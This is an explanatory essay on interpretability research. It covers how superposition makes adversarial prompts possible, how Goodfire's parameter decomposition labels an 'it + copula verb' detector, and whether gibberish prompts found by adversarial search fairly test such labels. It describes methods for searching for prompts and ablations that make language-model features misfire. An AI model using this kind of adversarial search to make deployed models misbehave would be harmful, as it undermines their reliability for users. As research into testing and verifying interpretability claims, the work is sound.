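Familiar words can explain why an evil twin works, but some gibberish prompts that activate a feature contain nothing related to its label. A possible reason is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the strength that the network reads for feature $j$ as

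$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is the interference from other features.

Suppose a network represents three features in only two dimensions: years in the direction (1, 0), street numbers in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and prices in the direction (0.6, −0.8). A later component treats a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.8.

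| Really present | Activation vector | Year reading | Street number reading | Price reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Street number | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Price | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.28 | 1 |
| Street number and price | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The network is always right when only one feature is present. If a street number and a price are both present, it detects a year and neither of the other two. A strong year would produce the same vector, (1.2, 0), so later components can't distinguish the two cases.

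A large model has smaller overlaps but many more of them. If 20 active features each overlap with the year direction by 0.05, half positively and half negatively, the overlaps cancel out. If a search finds 20 that all overlap positively, the overlaps add up to 1. Training reduces the interference on typical inputs, but a search looks for the inputs where it is largest. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that a network can learn to ignore small amounts of interference, but not the large sums that an attacker can produce.

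Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks whose features they knew. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, successful attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. In an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the number of active sparse autoencoder features in a late layer from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack hardly changed it.

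Neither study tested a language model. An image attack can change every pixel a little, but a prompt search has to choose whole tokens, and perhaps no token sequence produces the required combination. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that superposition is enough to cause such failures but isn't the only possible cause.

### Whether interference counts against a claim

Suppose a gibberish prompt in the example above contains a street number and a price, and the year feature fires. If the claim is that this feature fires only on years in every possible token sequence, the prompt refutes it. That is the natural reading of a claim meant to guarantee a model's behavior on any input. The overlap is in the weights, so anyone who derived the claim from them could have calculated it.

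But someone might only want to describe the algorithm the network learned. A pocket calculator gives 0.3333333 for 1 ÷ 3, and we still say that it divides. Similarly, they could say that the year feature detects years and treat the interference as something like a rounding error. That is reasonable if they state how much error they allow and on which inputs.

The most direct way to test these interpretations is to split the feature's reading on the failing prompt into the terms of the formula. Interference is likely if the reading comes from dozens of unrelated features, but it is a poor explanation if most of the reading comes from one term, such as the word "example" in a prompt for the "example" neuron. In a real model, however, the true directions are unknown, and a sparse autoencoder only approximates them.

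One could also remove the interference on ordinary text and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the model is using the overlaps, and a description of its algorithm should include them. If the predictions stay the same or improve, it is fair to call the overlaps noise. Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it.

Retraining a network from a different random start can also help show whether a failure is an accident of one set of weights. A failure that disappears after retraining probably is, while one that persists could be part of the algorithm, though the training data could also have produced the same overlaps in both networks. In the small networks, only 5% of attacks carried over to a retrained network when the features occurred independently, but 98% did when the training data determined how the features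 were arranged.

If the claim covers only text people write, it matters whether readable text produces the same sum. "Flat 40, £40" mentions a street number and a price, but the features for the two may not be active on the same token. A researcher would have to measure the year feature on many such phrases to find out.

Existing evil twins would allow a more general test. For a set of labeled features, one could compare activations on the original prompt, its twin and a readable paraphrase. If activations differ no more between the original and the twin than between the original and the paraphrase, failures on similar gibberish should count as evidence about ordinary text. If they differ much more, matching outputs would be a poor reason to trust a feature's behavior on gibberish.

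## Attention weights read as a grammar detector: what each constraint would test

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a claim read from them may seem to hold for every prompt too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and made detailed claims of this kind about what some of them do. One pair of pieces seems to detect the word "it" followed by "is", "seems" or a similar verb. The researchers tested their decomposition with an adversarial search that changed which pieces were switched off but not the prompts, so it tested a different claim from the one about "it".

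### Splitting weights into simple pieces

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, numbered from 0, and it learned from part of the Pile. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each of the model's 24 weight matrices outside the token embeddings as a sum of subcomponents and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so its output is always a multiple of one direction, $U_c$. The multiple is the dot product of the incoming activation vector with another direction, $V_c$. If the dot product is 3, the output is $3U_c$.

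A matrix can be split in endlessly many ways. The two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, is the sum of a piece that copies the horizontal part and a piece that copies the vertical part. It is equally the sum of two pieces that copy the parts along the diagonals. To choose among the possible splits, the method looks for one in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given token. A second network predicts how much each subcomponent matters at each token, a number from 0 to 1 called its causal importance. Training repeats these steps:

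1. Run the original model on text from the Pile and record its next-token probabilities.
2. Predict the importance $g$ of every subcomponent at every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, and one with an importance of 0 may be weakened by any amount or removed.
4. Choose the values of $r$ at random in one run. In another, use a gradient search to find values that change the model's output as much as possible.
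5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network so that the output stays close to the original, with penalties for high importance and for subcomponents that matter on many tokens.

The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents the researchers allowed for. On average, 205 of them have some importance at a given token. Layer 1, which contains the "it" detector, uses 15 subcomponents for its queries and 48 for its keys.

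### "It" followed by a verb

An attention head computes a query and a key for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and carries more information from tokens whose keys match the query well. Bushnaq and colleagues call the two pieces q:308 (in the query matrix) and k:218 (in the key matrix).

The readings of k:218 are high on "it", capitalized or not. Those of q:308 are high on most forms of "to be" and on other copulas (verbs that link a subject to a description), such as "seems", "appeared" and "becomes". The q:308 reading is still high when the verb follows "she" or "they", but removing q:308 in those cases usually doesn't change the output. q:308 tends to affect the output only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier.

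This is probably because a query has no effect unless some key matches it. The weights couple q:308 most strongly to two key subcomponents, k:218 and k:485. k:485 responds mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Both couplings are strongest in head 3 of the layer and weaker in head 5. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that q:308 and k:218 together form an "it + copula verb" detector, which responds whether or not "it" refers to something, as in "It is mine" and "It is raining" respectively.

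### An identity that no prompt can refute

The attention score is the number that measures how well a query matches a key. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $t'$, it is

$$Z_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} (x_t \cdot V_c)\,\big(U_c^\top R_\tau\, U_{c'}\big)\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at position $t$, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation by which the model takes account of the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. The sum runs over every pair of a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $c'$, 720 pairs in this layer, plus terms for the remainders. The first and last factors are the two readings. The middle factor, the coupling, depends only on the weights and the distance. If the readings are 3 and 4 and the coupling is 0.5, the pair adds 6 to the score.

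This formula holds for any prompt, English or gibberish, and for any way of splitting the matrices, because it only multiplies out the sum of pieces. In practice, the split isn't unique. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that decompositions of the same model from different random starts gave subcomponents whose best matches had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The formula is exact for each decomposition, but some may contain no close counterpart to q:308.

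The weights also support some informative claims about every prompt. The model rescales activation vectors to a standard length before this layer, so one could calculate the largest possible readings and use them to bound how much q:308 and k:218 can add to a score. This would be a proof from weights, like those for the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but it would not establish anything specific to "it" or verbs.

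The label also links high readings to particular words, and that link depends on which activation vectors the model produces. Any other token that gives k:218 a reading of 4 raises the score exactly as "it" would, even if the two tokens are nothing alike. By layer 1, each activation vector can contain information from earlier tokens, so the first comma in "it, however," might produce a high reading because of the word before it.

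### What the label takes from text

Bushnaq and colleagues describe weights, but their claim about "it" depends on sampled text in several ways. Their method used ablations on text from the Pile to decide how to split the matrices. The importance network was trained on the same text, so its output for a jumble of brackets is an extrapolation. People and language models also wrote the labels after looking at passages where the subcomponents were active.

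Even the measure of coupling needs data. It is meant to show whether a pair typically raises or lowers attention, which depends on the signs of the two readings. The weights don't determine which signs are typical, so Bushnaq and colleagues "cheat slightly" and use the sign of each subcomponent's average reading on tokens where it matters. This is sensible for text like the Pile, but with a coupling of 0.5, readings of −3 and −4 also add 6 to the score. A prompt that made both readings strongly negative would therefore raise attention just as "it is" does, without containing either word. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one for positive readings and one for negative. It would be worth checking whether this is true of q:308 or k:218 before relying on the label.

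When the researchers compared what different heads read and write, they gave more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, because they cared less about directions "where data do not exist". A search for strange prompts might find activations in those directions.

Vigouroux and Sharkey show that a decomposition can fail badly outside the data it was trained on. They decomposed a 12-layer model using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The subcomponents reproduced both completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on other text. The two prompts produce activations in only a few directions, and training did not determine what the subcomponents did in the other directions.

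They then trained a version that also had to preserve the model's behavior on ordinary Pile text. Each matrix had one large extra piece for whatever the two prompts didn't use. With this version, they could erase either completion while keeping the divergence on other text below 0.01. The Pile covers far more directions than two lines of Python, so q:308 should be much less affected by this problem. The problem could still arise for gibberish, which in other small models produces measurably different activations from natural prompts.

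A label can also be too broad within ordinary text. In a decomposition aimed at CSS, the language that styles web pages, Vigouroux and Sharkey found a subcomponent that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Someone who looked only at CSS might have labeled it "indentation", and could find the mistake by testing it on a Python file.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own detector, which they call "overzealous" because it often links a verb to an "it" far back in the text, even one in an earlier sentence with no grammatical connection to the verb. In the invented example "The dog had buried it. The neighbors were furious", "were" might attend to "it", although its subject is "neighbors". If the label means that "it" is the verb's subject, ordinary text is enough to refute it, and no search is needed. The weaker label "a copula somewhere after 'it'" fits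 these cases, but it describes only the order of two words, not the grammatical constructions that led the researchers to the pair.

### An adversary that changes the model instead of the prompt

The adversarial search in this work tests whether subcomponents with no importance are unnecessary. Removing them all at once isn't enough to show this. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score for "his" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only the second makes "his" much more likely. The method therefore requires unimportant subcomponents to be removable in any combination, including partially.

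There are far too many combinations to try each one, so a gradient search looks for the most damaging. Bushnaq and colleagues ran this search on the published decomposition, using 128 passages of 512 tokens. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. If the original model were certain of the next token, the altered model would give that token a probability of 0.44 at a divergence of 0.83, and about 3 in a billion billion at 40.2.

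The results are much more favorable under random ablation, which raises the model's average cross-entropy on held-out text only from 2.71 to 2.84. The result depends on how hard one searches for failures, as it did with the published circuits whose worst cases were many times worse than their averages. A claim of robustness to adversarial ablation therefore means little without the number of search steps.

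The researchers also looked at single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her", once with an adversary and once without. The table shows the probability of "her" when they kept only these subcomponents, and when they weakened the others at random or adversarially.

| Subcomponents in the account | Others removed | Others weakened at random | Others weakened adversarially |
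|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part account is easy to understand. Four parts carry to the next word the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Together they are enough to produce "her", with a higher probability than in the full model. But the other parts still matter, because the account leaves out whatever keeps competing predictions down, and an adversary can exploit this by leaving the competitors active. A 14-part account, found with random ablation only, failed in the same way.

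When the prompt was changed to "The lady lost", the same six parts alone still predicted "her". Someone who tested the account on similar sentences could have wrongly concluded that it was complete.

The account with 150 parts largely holds, since "her" keeps a probability of 0.443. But the adversary took only four steps, and an adversary of the same strength had helped select the 150 parts. A longer search might do more damage, given that the whole decomposition deteriorates quickly beyond 80 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say that this account still misses some of the computation. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they add that such results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods, which use random ablation or remove as much as they can.

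### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, even in principle. Unused subcomponents still add a little interference, and an adversary with complete freedom could remove only those whose interference is negative, so that the rest adds up and changes the output. Every subcomponent would then count as important, making a short description of the computation impossible. The researchers concede that unused subcomponents are slightly involved in the output, but think a shorter description is usually worth the loss, because this involvement matters only for extremely rare combinations of ablation and text.

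The adversary in these tests must use the same values of $r$ for all 128 passages, so it can't tailor them to the interference in one passage and has to find a fault that affects many.

They also suggest a practical standard, which is to judge a decomposition by the ablations someone might realistically perform on text they care about. Suppose an engineer wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and removes the subcomponents that matter only on biology texts. The decomposition is still usable if the edited model then makes mistakes on one cooking recipe, but it is wrong in a way that matters if the model makes mistakes on thousands of unrelated texts. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

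This is close to the argument for naturalness constraints on prompts. In both cases, an unrestricted search finds failures that depend on an improbable coincidence, and a restriction keeps the failures that someone might encounter. But researchers can choose never to perform a harmful ablation, while they can't control what users type. "Nobody would realistically write this prompt" is therefore a prediction about other people, some of whom may want the model to fail.

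Searching over ablations also tests a different kind of claim from searching over prompts. An ablation alters a model that normally runs with all its parts, so if it breaks the model, it refutes a claim about which parts are needed, not about how the model responds to a text. Strange prompts can test the second kind of claim because they run through the unaltered model. The label for q:308 and k:218 could therefore be wrong on many prompts even if the decomposition withstood every ablation on text from the Pile.

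A prompt search could still apply the rule about shared choices. It could look for a single word that makes the detector misfire when substituted for "it" in 128 different sentences, rather than rewriting one sentence until the detector misfires. Such a word would show a systematic fault, and nobody would have to judge the fluency of each sentence. But the word might be a fragment of Cyrillic, so the rule doesn't guarantee readable text.

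### A hypothetical test of the label

The following test is hypothetical, and so are the results in it. Suppose a researcher measures how much q:308 and k:218 add to the attention score in head 3 when a passage contains "it is" or "it seems", and takes as the threshold the value that nine in ten of these cases exceed. The claim is that the pair exceeds this threshold only if the earlier token is "it" and the later one is a copula. It comes in three versions:

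- **Corpus text:** the claim holds for every passage in the Pile.
- **Readable English:** it holds for every text that fluent readers accept as something a person could have written.
- **Every token sequence:** it holds for anything up to 512 tokens long, the most that the model can process.

The third version includes the other two, but the second doesn't include the first, because the Pile also contains program code and mathematical markup.

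A search would then swap tokens to maximize the pair's contribution to the score. The search should exclude the word "it" from the whole prompt, since a neighboring token may carry information about that word. The table shows which versions a prompt scoring above the threshold would refute, based only on the rule used to find the prompt.

| Source of the prompt | Hypothetical example | Corpus text | Readable English | Every token sequence |
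|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | A jumble of brackets and word fragments | No | No | Yes |
| Fluency penalty | "this was and this was and this was" | No | Only if readers accept it | Yes |
| Edit budget | "Days later this was announced", from a passage with "it" | Only if the edited text is also in the Pile | Only if readers accept it | Yes |
| Human screening | "That seems to be the best hotel in Leeds" | Only if it is also in the Pile | Yes | Yes |
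| Scan of the corpus | A comment in a program | Yes | Only if readers accept it | Yes |

A prompt's source matters only because it determines what one knows about the prompt. If a free search happened to return the sentence about the hotel, and readers accepted that sentence, it would refute the claim about readable English just as well.

An edit budget can also help in choosing a label, which the table doesn't show. "Days later it was announced" and "Days later this was announced" differ by one word, so if both exceed the threshold, the label should probably be "it or this". A jumble of brackets doesn't help choose a label in this way. Human screening provides the most direct evidence about readable English, though a strict screen also discards some text that people wrote.

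As with the "example" neuron, a researcher can skip the search and test the version about corpus text by counting how often the pair exceeds the threshold in the Pile without "it" and a copula.

The researcher should record the two readings separately for every counterexample. If both are positive, the label omits a word that works like "it". If both are negative, the pair may have a second function. One could then keep the label by restricting it to positive readings, but it would no longer cover every case in which the pair raises attention. The test should also use the pair's contribution to the score rather than its causal importance, because the formula gives the contribution exactly for any prompt, while causal importance comes from a network trained on the Pile. A large contribution may still have little effect if other pairs outweigh it. Recomputing the head's attention without the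 pair's term would show whether the contribution had much effect.

For very short prompts, testing every possible input avoids the question about naturalness. The model has 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token prompts. A model this small could probably process them all on a single graphics card. The result would settle the claim for every two-token sequence, readable or not. With three tokens, there are more than 100 trillion prompts, too many to run.

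### Whether strange prompts are a fair test

The purpose of weight-based methods is a good reason to accept strange prompts as evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues criticize activation-based methods partly because they make it hard to predict how a model will behave on a different kind of text. A label that holds only on the Pile has the same problem, even if it was read from the weights.

Some predictions from weights have succeeded in situations the model never encountered. Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one specific to NumPy and the other to pandas. As they had predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This strongly supports their account of those subcomponents, but it tested edited weights on ordinary prompts rather than the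 original weights on strange ones. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model, reports that fine-tuning worked better when it changed just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This suggests that the label was useful, though not that only German activates the subcomponent.

One can argue, though, that these methods were never meant to describe the model on all inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the approach, defines a good decomposition as one that uses as few components as possible to reproduce the network's behavior "on its training distribution". Training pushed the model to treat "it is" consistently, but did not push it to keep jumbled brackets from producing a high reading in k:218. If they do produce one, it may be an accident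 of the weights that reveals little about what the model learned. Including every such accident would make the description longer without improving its account of English.

This second argument is convincing when the label describes what the pair does in text like the Pile, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues use it, but not when someone uses the label to predict what will happen elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output direction of one subcomponent that responds to the beginnings of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They measured side effects on text from the Pile, which was enough for a demonstration. If a company made a similar edit to q:308 in a public chatbot, the edit would affect every prompt that gives q:308 a high reading, including gibberish from users. The company would need the label to hold for those prompts too,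 so a counterexample from a free search would be a fair objection.
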